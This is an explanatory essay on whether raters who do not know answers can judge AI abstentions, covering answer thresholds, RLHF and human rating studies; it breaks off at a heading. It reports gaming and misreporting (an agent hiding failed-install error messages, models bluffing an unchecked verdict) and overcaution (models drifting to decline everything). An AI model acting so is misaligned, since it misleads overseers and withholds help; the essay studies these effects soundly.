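# Can human raters who do not know the answer judge whether an AI was right to decline?

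## When is an AI right to say it does not know?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer most of the questions people ask them, and some of the answers are false. A model can also decline to answer because it lacks the knowledge, which researchers call an abstention. Developers want to know whether an abstention was a good response so that they can compare and train models. They leave much of this judgment to raters, people who score responses or pick the better of two, but who often don't know the right answer themselves.

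In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None abstained, and all three were wrong. PGGB is the PanGenome Graph Builder, software that Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues developed to represent the variation between many genomes in a single graph (*Building pangenome graphs*, 2024).

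Suppose a rater who has never worked with genomes sees this question with two responses. One confidently gives the Gaussian expansion, and the other reads "I don't know what PGGB stands for." The abstention is better because the Gaussian expansion is false, but the rater can't tell. If the confident response instead read "PanGenome Graph Builder", it would be the better one, but to this rater it would look exactly as plausible and unfamiliar as the Gaussian version. Even then, the model that abstained didn't necessarily make a mistake. That depends on what it would have answered if it had tried, which the rater can't see.

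### Abstentions, refusals, hedges and questions back

*Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention research by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. In its framework, a model should abstain if the question is unanswerable, if the model's confidence in its response is too low, or if the question or the response conflicts with human values. The last condition covers safety refusals, where whether the AI should decline has little to do with what it knows. For example, an AI that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may know how to make one. For judging knowledge, it works better to define abstention more narrowly, as a response in which the AI declines to answer because it does not know or is not sure enough.

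Mixing policy refusals with "don't know" answers can badly distort a measurement. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 1,200 questions that records the two separately. One small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, issued policy refusals on 67% of the test questions, a mix of trivia, science, medicine and deliberately unanswerable items. Counting all non-answers together would have made it look like the most cautious of the nine models.

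Hedges, which give an answer but mark it as uncertain, as in "Most likely red," are harder to classify. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of unanswerable questions, defines abstention as any response that refrains from directly answering, including caveats and partial answers. The grading guide in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a test of robots that answer questions about their surroundings, instead lists "Most likely red" as an answer. The robot test's convention is more useful here because a hedge, unlike an abstention, contains an answer that a rater can check against the facts.

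A request for clarification differs from a flat "I don't know" because it moves the user towards an answer. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned, so a good response asks for it. Kirichenko and colleagues still count this as abstention. OpenAI (2025) distinguishes the two in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In one example, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI approves of a response that admits the label is hard to read and asks for the name of the medication. It rejects both a guess of ibuprofen and a bare "I can't answer that."

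### Three facts behind a verdict

Whether an AI was right to decline depends on whether anyone could find the answer, how likely that model was to get it right, and how much harm a wrong answer would have done.

Many questions have no findable answer. Kirichenko and colleagues group them into six kinds: questions that nobody has settled, questions with a false premise, questions whose answers may have changed since the model's training, questions of personal viewpoint, questions that leave out necessary background, and questions that leave unclear what the user meant. Even when an answer exists, a model may have no way to find it. Many people's birthdays, for example, appear in no public source, and a model that gives a date for one of them is making it up.

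The model's own chance of success is easiest to see where the answer is beyond dispute. An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters that a fixed calculation produces from any piece of text. Every text has exactly one, and a laptop can compute it instantly. OpenAI nonetheless wants the model to give the hash of "hello" but not the hash of "gremlin". Programming tutorials repeat the hash of "hello" all over the web, so the model can recall it. The model is less likely to get the hash of "gremlin" right, so it should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that does the calculation.

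That chance can change as the model works. OpenAI treats "This question is too hard for me" as a violation when the question is a contest mathematics problem, but finds only minor issues in a response that reports several failed attempts and then admits it could not solve the problem. A model that can search the web should look up the population of Paraguay before it answers or abstains. By the same reasoning, a model that can run code has no excuse for abstaining on "gremlin". The relevant chance is therefore the one the model would have had after sensible use of the time and tools available to it.

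Most of the harm from an error occurs outside the conversation. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing a capacity limit for an elevator does more damage than inventing an acronym, and that overstating the limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student revise. A model that is 80% sure of either answer might reasonably answer the student but decline to give the elevator's limit.

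An answer key, meaning a set of reference answers for grading, shows whether a question has a findable answer. It also shows whether a rival response is wrong, which helps when comparing two responses. But it does not show how likely the model was to answer correctly or how harmful an error would be, so even a rater who knows the answer may misjudge an abstention. The rater may assume that the model should have answered just because an answer existed.

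*Know2Guess* makes this mistake by counting every abstention on a question with a reference answer as unnecessary. By that count, Qwen3-8B abstained unnecessarily on 312 of 867 such questions (35.99%). Some of those abstentions probably were unnecessary, but Qwen3-8B got only a little over half of the questions it attempted right, and it presumably knew less about the ones it declined. The paper reports a separate prompt that required an answer every time, but only for three other models, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the 312 questions Qwen3-8B would have got right. The error worth counting is over-abstention, which means declining a question that the model would have answered correctly often enough to make answering worthwhile. Measuring it requires testing what the model could have answered and setting a number for "often enough".

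### The answer threshold

The number comes out of a short calculation. Give a correct answer 1 point, an abstention 0 points, and a wrong answer a penalty of L points. Let p be the probability that the model's answer would be correct. Answering then earns, on average,

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L.

This beats the 0 points for abstaining exactly when

p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. If an error is three times as bad as a correct answer is good, L is 3 and the threshold is 3/4, so the model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right and abstain when it is less likely than that. The table applies the rule to a model with a 60% chance of being right.

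| Penalty for an error (L) | Answer threshold | Average score for answering at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

In the top row, errors carry no penalty, so any chance of being right is a reason to guess. Ordinary accuracy scores work like this, since they give zero for both a wrong answer and an "I don't know". Some human exams discourage guessing by taking marks off for wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine, and earlier versions of the American SAT.

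*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of programs that can decline to classify something, traces the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. His version uses penalties instead of points: 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error and c for declining. The average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so answering is better than declining when p is above 1 − c. This is the same threshold on a different scale, with c equal to 1/(1 + L). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the program should answer above 0.8, and notes that the exact probability doesn't matter once it is clear which side of the threshold it falls on. The decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. Someone judging an abstention therefore needs only a rough idea of p, unless it is close to the threshold.

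Fixing L is a different sort of problem, because it is partly a matter of judgement. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. That order seems sensible, but it cannot tell a model when to answer, because it leaves out the distances. If a wrong answer is barely worse than none, the model should nearly always guess; if it is far worse, hardly ever. Users seldom state how much an error would hurt them. Two raters who imagine different users can disagree about the same abstention without either of them getting a fact wrong. (Hedging complicates this further: a warning probably makes an error less costly, and the calculation above has no place for it.)

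For some abstentions, though, the verdict is the same for almost any value of L. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, all with known answers, and Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of them. When the instructions told the model to make its best guess, its accuracy rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%, while its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. If the answers it was already giving stayed about the same, roughly one in ten of the new guesses was right. At that rate, guessing is better than declining only if an error does less than about a tenth as much harm as a correct answer does good. As a group, the abstentions were therefore right for nearly any purpose, though a minority were not, and the totals don't show which ones.

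### Good decisions and lucky ones

Under the threshold, whether a model should answer depends on its chance of being right given the information it has, so the result of a single question can be misleading. With L = 3, a model with a 60% chance of being right should abstain. If it guesses and happens to be correct, a rater with an answer key will give it full marks, even though guessing in that position loses 0.6 points per question on average. A model with a 90% chance should answer, but the same rater will see an error one time in ten. When a model abstains, the rater can only consider what the result might have been if it had answered.

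A user who gets a lucky answer is still better off than one who gets "I don't know", so a rater can reasonably prefer the lucky answer. Luck also averages out over many questions. If raters gave every correct answer its point and every wrong answer its full penalty, the average score would favour answering when p is above the threshold and abstaining when it is below, without anyone working out p for a single question. But this works only if raters can spot the wrong answers.

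### How a rating reaches the model

Ratings affect more than the response being rated because developers train models on them. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, developers usually start with a model that has only learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of instructions carried out well. They then optimise it on human feedback and, more recently, on tasks where a program can check the result.

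The human feedback usually consists of preference data, which developers collect by showing raters a question with two responses and having them mark the better one. People cannot read everything a model produces during training, so the developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model. It takes a question and a response and returns a number, and it is trained to return a higher number for the preferred response than for the rejected one. In the standard version, the difference between the two numbers determines the predicted probability that a rater would prefer one response to the other.

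In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then scores the chatbot's responses in place of the rater, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, trains the chatbot directly on the raters' comparisons, without a separate reward model. Either way, the chatbot learns from what raters preferred, with no separate information about whether they were right.

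In the PGGB case, the preference data would contain the question, the two responses and which one the rater preferred. They would not include how likely the abstaining model was to get the acronym right, or how bad a wrong answer would be. They also would not show whether the rater recognised "PanGenome Graph Builder" or just thought it sounded like something a scientist would say.

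## Why does a rater who cannot check answers end up rewarding them?

Any rater can recognise an abstention and mark it down for being unhelpful. But to mark down "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as a wrong expansion of PGGB, a rater has to know something about genome software or look it up. If raters who do neither give the answer the benefit of the doubt, guessing scores better than it should, even though none of them wants false answers.

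### A small model of the rater

A simple model shows how much better guessing scores. Its numbers are only illustrations. Suppose that raters either accept an answer, which earns it 1 point, or reject it, which earns it 0. They reject wrong answers at a rate d, the error detection rate, and correct answers at a rate f, the false alarm rate. Every abstention gets the same credit, a, between 0 and 1. If the AI's answer has a probability p of being correct, answering earns on average

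p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d) = (1 − d) + p(d − f).

As long as raters reject wrong answers more often than correct ones, abstaining earns more exactly when

p < (a − (1 − d)) / (d − f).

For a perfect rater, d is 1 and f is 0, so the right-hand side reduces to a, and the credit equals the answer threshold. A threshold of a = 0.5 means that an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good.

Suppose a stays at 0.5, but raters catch only 60% of errors and have a false alarm rate of 10%. An answer that is certain to be wrong then earns 0.4 points on average, because raters miss 40% of errors. The threshold falls to (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.2, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the AI has more than a one-in-five chance of being right. If raters catch only 40% of errors (d = 0.4), even an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0.6 points on average, which is more than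 an abstention earns, so the AI always does better by answering.

A credit of 0.5 also matches what happens when raters compare an answer with an abstention, if they pick the answer unless they think it is wrong. The abstention then wins a share pf + (1 − p)d of the comparisons, which is more than half exactly when p is below the threshold for a = 0.5. With d = 0.4, the abstention loses most comparisons even when the answers are always false.

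A developer who knew d and f could correct for them by raising the credit to (1 − d) + t(d − f), where t is the desired threshold. In the case with d = 0.6, a credit of 0.775 restores a threshold of 0.75.

| Error detection rate (d) | False alarm rate (f) | Threshold when a = 0.5 | Credit needed for a threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.775 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | none (always answer) | 0.825 |
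| 0.2 | 0.1 | none (always answer) | 0.875 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | none (always answer) | no credit works |

The corrections look small, but the room for error shrinks quickly as d falls. The model abstains selectively only if the credit for abstaining lies between 1 − d, which an answer sure to be wrong earns, and 1 − f, which an answer sure to be right earns. With d = 0.6, that range is 0.4 to 0.9. With d = 0.2, it is only 0.8 to 0.9, and raising the credit from 0.81 to 0.89 moves the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9.

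When d equals f, there is no range left. Answering earns 1 − d whatever p is, so the AI does best either to answer everything or to decline everything. The PGGB rater is in this position if the true and the false expansion look equally plausible. A rater's ignorance favours confident answers only if the rater is also trusting. A suspicious rater who rejected 70% of all unfamiliar answers, true or false, would teach an AI to decline everything at a = 0.5.

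In practice, d also varies with the topic. Suppose raters catch 90% of errors on everyday questions but only 20% on specialist ones, with f = 0.1 for both. A threshold of 0.75 then requires a credit of 0.7 on everyday questions and 0.875 on specialist ones. If the developer uses 0.7 for both, the AI never has a reason to abstain on specialist questions, which are probably the ones where it most often needs to. Using 0.875 for both would give the AI a reason to decline any everyday question it is less than about 97% sure of.

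### Why beating chance is not enough

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a grader with the same two error rates and the same formula for the average reward, but gave the AI no option to abstain. In their analysis, the outcome of training depends on the sign of d − f, known as Youden's index. If it is positive, wrong answers disappear. If it is zero, the AI learns nothing from the ratings, and if it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. They tested this by training a small language model to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted grades. Accuracy rose when the index was above zero and fell when it was below. Above zero, noise mostly slowed learning without changing the end result.

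This suggests that enough ratings can make up for mediocre raters, but that can fail when the AI has the option to abstain. With d = 0.4 and f = 0.1, the index is 0.3, so the ratings favour correct answers over wrong ones. They also favour wrong answers over abstentions, and collecting more of the same ratings won't change that.

The analysis also assumes that the AI sometimes produces a correct answer, because training can't reinforce something that never occurs. On a question far beyond the AI's knowledge, every attempt is wrong, so the AI can improve only by abstaining, which these ratings discourage.

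Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models on a reward that similarly left some answers unchecked. In one task, the model had to say whether a Python function was correct. If it said the function was buggy, it had to give an input on which the function failed. A program checked this, and the model received a reward of r if the counterexample was valid and nothing if it was not. If the model said the function was correct, it received a fixed reward of b without any check, even when the function had a bug.

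On a buggy function, an honest attempt that succeeds with probability p earns pr on average, while the bluff always earns b. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the two in seven conditions, which also covered logic problems and grade-school mathematics. When pr was above b at the start, no run ended with the model relying almost entirely on the unchecked response. When pr started below b, most runs ended that way, but some that started just below b recovered because training raised p quickly enough.

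In the mathematics condition, the unchecked response was "I don't know", and the risk was that the model would stop attempting problems. The same calculation can produce bluffing or excessive caution, depending on which response is rewarded without a check. A trusting rater who doesn't know the answers rewards confident answers without checking them, which can encourage bluffing.

### What happens when abstention earns more

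Raising the reward for abstaining is the obvious remedy, but it is easy to raise it too far. When Bottman and Oblomkov made the average reward for the honest attempt three times that for the bluff, both of their code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes a similar danger for rewards that penalise errors and give nothing for abstaining. If answering everything loses points on average and certain other conditions hold, the model drifts towards declining everything. Its average score rises towards zero as a result, which the paper notes looks like improvement on a training curve. Under a common way of rescaling rewards, when the model rarely answers, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1, which moves the answer threshold to 0.5 regardless of the penalty the developer chose.

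Human raters may also give abstentions less credit than a developer wants. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) models a decision-maker who consults an expert without knowing whether the expert is competent. Some questions in the model are unsolvable. Competent experts can answer all the others, while incompetent experts can't answer any. The expert wants to look competent, but admitting ignorance hurts their reputation because incompetent experts are more often ignorant.

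In this model, uninformed experts prefer to guess even if the decision-maker later learns the right answer. Honesty becomes possible if the decision-maker instead learns whether the question was solvable. Only competent experts can tell that a question is unsolvable, so "I don't know" can then count in an expert's favour.

A chatbot in training has no career to protect, so the model doesn't apply to it directly. But a rater who takes "I don't know" as the mark of a weak chatbot will give that response little credit for much the same reason. An answer key wouldn't remove that reason, but information about whether anyone could have answered the question might.

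### When the rater sees only part of what happened

The small model takes the detection rate as given. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an earlier step, how the rater forms a belief about what happened. The rater compares two runs of an AI agent on a task but sees only a partial record of each, such as a log file. From the record, the rater infers what happened and estimates how good the outcome was. The rater then chooses between the runs with some randomness, favoring the one with the higher estimate. The training algorithm treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything.

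Let J be the true average value of an AI's behaviour, and J_obs its average value in the rater's eyes. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, RLHF favours the behaviour with the highest J_obs. The two values differ because raters overestimate some runs and underestimate others:

J_obs = J + average overestimation − average underestimation.

Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two failures, each relative to a reference behaviour. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the behaviour more on average, and it looks better to them. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the behaviour less on average, but it is actually worse. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

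Their main theorem compares the truly best behaviour with the one that looks best to the rater. It assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and that the best-looking behaviour has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the truly best one. The gap between J_obs and J is therefore larger for the best-looking behaviour. By the equation above, that requires more overestimation or less underestimation, so the best-looking behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

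One of their examples is close to abstention. An agent installs a graphics driver and can then stop or try to install CUDA, a program that runs calculations on graphics cards. Stopping is worth 1, a successful installation 11 and a failed one −4. The agent can also discard error messages, so that a failure leaves the same log as stopping. A hidden failure is worth −4 − r, where r measures how much the rater dislikes the concealment.

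Suppose the rater sees no mention of CUDA in the log and puts the probability of a hidden failure at h. The silent log then looks worth 1 − h(5 + r), while an open failure looks worth −4. Hiding the error looks better whenever

h < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 5, the agent hides its errors unless the rater is more than 50% suspicious.

If the installation has less than a one in three chance of succeeding, the agent should stop after the driver. But RLHF never selects stopping here, because to the rater, an attempt with hidden errors looks the same as stopping if it fails and better if it succeeds. If the rater is suspicious enough, the agent no longer hides errors, but the rater also suspects agents that honestly stopped. Attempting the installation openly then looks best, however likely it is to fail.

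### The same theorem when the hidden fact is the truth

Question answering fits this framework if the hidden part of the run is whether the answer is true. The rater sees the question and the response, and a true answer may look exactly like a false one. If the rater believes that an answer of this kind is right with probability q, and an error costs L points as before, RLHF favours answering when

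q > L / (1 + L).

This is the usual answer threshold, except that the rater's belief has replaced the AI's own chance of being right.

If L is 3 and the rater thinks answers of this kind are right 80% of the time, each answer looks worth 0.2 points. The rater therefore scores answering above abstaining, even on questions the AI has only a 30% chance of getting right. Answering those questions actually loses 1.8 points on average. By Lang and colleagues' definition, this is deceptive inflation, whether or not the AI has anything like an intention to deceive.

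If the rater's trust is only 60%, each answer looks worth −0.6 points. RLHF then favours declining everything, including questions that the AI has a 95% chance of getting right. That counts as overjustification, because the AI gives up real value to avoid an unfairly low rating. (The name fits better when an AI pads a good answer with pages of reasoning to reassure a doubtful rater.)

A rater whose trust is accurate on average can still reward answering over abstaining. Suppose an AI is certain of 70% of the questions and has a one-in-three chance on the rest, so it is right 80% of the time. Answering everything earns 0.2 points per question, which matches the rater's estimate. Abstaining on the hard questions would earn 0.7. But if the rater still expects only 80% of the AI's answers to be right, the rater will estimate its score at 0.14, because it gives fewer answers and gets no extra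 trust for them.

A perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the AI behaved would adjust for that behavior. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs and J coincide in this case, but they call it unrealistic.

The theorem doesn't establish how large these effects are in practice. It describes the behaviour that looks best to the rater after unlimited comparisons, and a real training run may stop well short of that. Lang and colleagues also acknowledge that people don't calculate expected values over everything that might have happened. They think real raters would probably do at least as badly as the idealised one, which seems plausible but doesn't follow from the theorem.

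One possible fix is to give the training algorithm information about what the rater could see and believe. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had gone wrong, and the algorithm found the best behaviour in three. But some outcomes still look identical to the rater, so the ratings may reveal only the average value of those outcomes.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests showing the reward model only what the rater saw. That makes sense when the rater sees a log file and the reward model would otherwise receive the whole run. But in an ordinary chat, both already have the same text. The suggestion also assumes that the reward model can't interpret that text better than the rater can, and a reward model may well recognise "PanGenome Graph Builder" when the rater doesn't.

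### Demonstrations from people who know more or less

Chatbots can learn to guess before anyone rates their answers, while they are still learning to imitate example answers written by people. In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that even correct examples can teach a model to make things up. In his example, reported by The Decoder, a training question asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the answer given is "Solo". A model that already knows the film learns to state what it knows, but one that doesn't learns to give a name anyway.

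The opposite mismatch teaches a model to withhold answers it knows. If the demonstrators know less than the model and honestly write "I don't know" to questions it could answer, the model learns by imitation to decline where they would. In both cases, the demonstration reflects what its writer knew, and the writer usually can't tell what the model knows.

Goldberg (2023) spelled out the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* and extended it to models that learn from another chatbot's output. A small model that imitates a larger one may copy answers it has no basis for. It may also copy abstentions on questions that the larger model could not answer correctly but the small one could.

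Some readers of Goldberg's essay objected that training can change the whole network, so the model might learn that the film's name is "Solo". Goldberg had already allowed for this. Memorising one answer does no harm, but developers want the model to generalise to new questions, and when it is trained on an answer it didn't know, it generalises the habit of answering. Whether that habit outweighs the facts a model picks up is an empirical question. One reader pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, a model trained on demonstrations made things up less often than models that went on to RLHF.

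Schulman and Goldberg saw reinforcement learning as part of the remedy. The model produces its own answers, so training can respond to what it gets right. Goldberg expected made-up answers to receive bad scores in the long run, until the model learned to rely on its knowledge or abstain. This assumes that raters catch most errors. If they catch only 40%, most made-up answers receive good scores, however long training lasts.

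More knowledgeable people therefore have opposite effects at the two stages, because as demonstrators they give the model more answers it has no basis for, and as raters they catch more of its guesses.

Schulman noted that raters sometimes lack the information to verify a claim, and that comparisons record which answer is better but not by how much. The Decoder quoted him as saying that RLHF depends on "what's convincing, what sounds right".

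## Do people rate wrong answers above admissions of ignorance?

In the small model of the rater, each abstention earned a fixed credit, in most examples half that of an accepted answer. Real people seem to give much less. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 American adults rated chatbot responses to general questions on subjects such as health, law and physics. On average, participants were most satisfied with correct answers. They were more satisfied with false answers than with abstentions, even though they thought the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones.

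### How people scored the three kinds of response

Nahar and colleagues took 36 questions from TruthfulQA, a public test with reference answers, and skipped polarising and obscure topics. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a correct answer to each question and a false answer in a similar form. The abstentions read "I'm unable to answer that question" ("I am" in Gemini's version). Some participants saw a version that also gave a reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

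Each participant rated 18 responses, each to a different question. Participants in one group saw no abstentions, those in two groups saw two, and those in another two groups saw four. The remaining responses were split equally between correct and false answers. In each pair of groups, one got reasons with its abstentions and the other didn't. Participants rated their satisfaction with every response from 1 to 5, and the accuracy of every answer on a similar scale.

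The group without abstentions gave an average satisfaction of 3.38. Correct answers scored about 0.75 points above false ones, which puts the two at roughly 3.75 and 3.0. Abstentions scored far lower:

| Abstentions among the 18 responses | Satisfaction, no reason given | Satisfaction, reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

People gave unexplained abstentions close to the lowest possible score. When abstentions were rare, giving a reason raised their scores considerably, but they still scored about a point below false answers. When abstentions were frequent, the gain from giving a reason was too small to distinguish from chance.

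Nahar and colleagues measured participants' dislike of uncertainty with six questionnaire items, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." The gap in satisfaction between answers and abstentions was just over 1.9 points for both high and low scorers. However, high scorers were worse at telling correct answers from false ones, and they gave better overall ratings to a chatbot that never abstained.

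After the 18 responses, participants rated the chatbot on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. Across all participants, these overall ratings didn't differ significantly between the five groups, so a few disappointing responses apparently didn't spoil the general impression. This is little reassurance about training, because preference data usually record judgments of single responses, and abstentions did worst on those. Abstaining also didn't lead participants to rate the chatbot's other answers as more accurate than those of the chatbot that always answered.

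### Is it ignorance, or just dislike of getting no answer?

The satisfaction question was "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?" A participant could give a low score without thinking that the AI should have answered, just as a passenger can be dissatisfied that the pilot won't take off in fog and still agree with the decision. Nahar and colleagues didn't ask whether declining was right. Participants also never had to act on the answers they rated, so a false answer had no consequences for them.

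The choice of questions probably lowered the ratings of abstentions too. All 36 had known answers, and people can reasonably expect a capable chatbot to know the answer to an ordinary question about health or geography. Some participants may have rated an abstention 1 because they thought the chatbot should have answered, and they may have been right. The same people might be more forgiving of an abstention about PGGB. The wording could also have lowered ratings, because "I'm unable to answer that question" doesn't mention a lack of knowledge and a participant might read it as a safety refusal or a technical fault. Giving a reason may have helped partly by clearing that up.

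Nahar and colleagues conclude that people value a definite answer for its own sake, and they warn that training on such preferences could teach a model to guess. They argue that participants noticed false answers were less accurate than correct ones but still preferred the false answers to abstentions. However, the average accuracy rating was 3.50, and correct answers scored about 0.8 higher than false ones, so false answers scored roughly 3.1 out of 5, slightly above the middle of the scale. Participants half believed the typical false answer, so it isn't strange that they were fairly satisfied with it.

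Two things could be lowering the relative score of abstentions. Raters may not know enough to catch errors, which corresponds to a low error detection rate, d, in the small model. They may also dislike getting no answer, which corresponds to a low credit for abstentions, a, and would affect even a rater who knew every answer.

Participants' dislike of abstentions could favor guessing even if they detected every error. Suppose they had known exactly which answers were false and given those the minimum score of 1, while still giving correct answers 3.75. An answer with probability p of being correct would then score 1 + 2.75p on average. That is higher than the 1.23 for an unexplained abstention when p is above about 0.08, and higher than the 1.91 for a rare, explained abstention when p is above about 0.33. An AI with a one-in-ten chance of being right would therefore score better by guessing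 than by declining without giving a reason. These figures are rough, because fully informed raters might also score abstentions differently. With the scores participants actually gave, answering scores higher at any probability, because even false answers outscore abstentions.

Giving raters the facts would therefore fix only part of the problem, because their scores also depend on what developers ask them to judge. If developers ask how useful a response was, experts and novices alike will give abstentions low scores.

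### Raters spot a refusal more easily than an error

An earlier study, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), found the same imbalance in a different kind of task. Crowdworkers checked 900 texts for ten types of error, including factual errors and refusals. Most of the texts came from language models, which had summarised news articles, described products or written how-to guides. A separate group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

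The first group's agreement was 0.94 on whether a text was a refusal, but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, where 1 means perfect agreement. This fits the assumption that any rater can recognise an abstention, while recognising an error takes work. Agreement doesn't measure how many errors the raters caught, since two people who believe the same false claim also agree.

Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall scores. Refusals lowered them most, while factual errors and misstatements of the material in the request had a much smaller effect.

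This evidence bears less directly on abstention than it may seem, because "refusal" here covered any failure to carry out a reasonable request. A model that is given a news article and asked to summarize it has the information it needs, so a response like "I can't help you with that" is a failure. The low weight on factual errors is harder to justify, because an invented fact in a summary is a serious fault, but the raters' ignorance can explain it.

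A second experiment tested whether confident wording hides errors. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers checked the texts for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in the authoritative texts.

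Excluding refusals, the researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without special instructions, probably because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers, however, thought the cautious texts contained more errors. The researchers acknowledge that they were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis, but bias in their checking seems unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy.

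Dislike can also make raters judge a text as less accurate. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a text a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it down for factual errors, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. A rater annoyed by a cautious response may likewise come to think it is wrong, which makes it hard to tell from ordinary ratings whether a low score reflects the rater's ignorance or dislike.

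### What people trust when they can't know the answer

To keep prior knowledge out of the experiment, *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used national capitals that almost nobody knows, chosen because players of an online trivia site found them hardest. In the first task, 25 participants saw a question, such as the capital of Palau, and only the opening words of a response from an AI called Marvin. The opening was emphatic ("I'm certain it's"), hedged ("I'm not sure, maybe it's") or plain ("It's"). Participants chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later.

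Participants relied on answers with emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer in about 90% of cases. They relied on answers with plain openings as much as on those with emphatic ones, so people who don't know the answer take an AI to be sure unless it expresses doubt.

Zhou and colleagues then let new participants play 50 rounds with complete answers and told them the result after each one. Relying on a correct answer earned 1 point, relying on a wrong one lost 1 point, and looking up the answer instead earned nothing. This is the scoring rule from the first section with L = 1, applied to the person instead of the AI. Relying therefore made sense when Marvin was more than 50% likely to be right.

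For one group, Marvin was emphatic when right and hedged when wrong. After about 20 rounds, these participants relied on emphatic answers 99% of the time and on hedged ones about 1% of the time. They still didn't know the capitals, but they had learned to judge Marvin's answers by how confident he sounded.

For another group, Marvin gave five wrong answers in emphatic wording during the first 20 rounds. Participants relied on those answers 73% of the time. They made the best choice in 76% of the early rounds and in only 86% of the later ones, even though Marvin's wording had by then become reliable. When Marvin instead hedged five correct answers, participants started worse, at 66%, but recovered to 98%. In this game, emphatic wrong answers hurt participants' choices for longer than hedged correct answers did. Each group had only 25 people, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth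 to remove people who weren't trying, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

These participants were deciding whether to act on an answer, not rating it. Someone can respond to a hedge as intended, by looking the answer up, and still give the response a poor score. Zhou and colleagues found a slight bias against hedged text in existing preference data. The participants' learning also depended on feedback. A rater who never finds out which answers were right cannot learn that one chatbot's "I'm certain" is more reliable than another's, and so is in the same position as the people who saw only the opening words.

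How much weight people give a hedge also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) repeated the opening-words task with 45 bilingual speakers for each of three languages, who answered half the questions in English and half in French, German or Japanese. Participants relied on emphatic openings about 65% of the time on average, well below the earlier figure of nearly 90% but still high for answers they hadn't seen.

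The same bilingual people relied more on answers that opened with a hedge in Japanese than in English. Hedges are a normal part of polite Japanese, so "I think" conveys less doubt in Japanese. A developer couldn't assume that English results on how raters treat hedged answers also hold in Japanese.

### Confidence helps until it proves wrong

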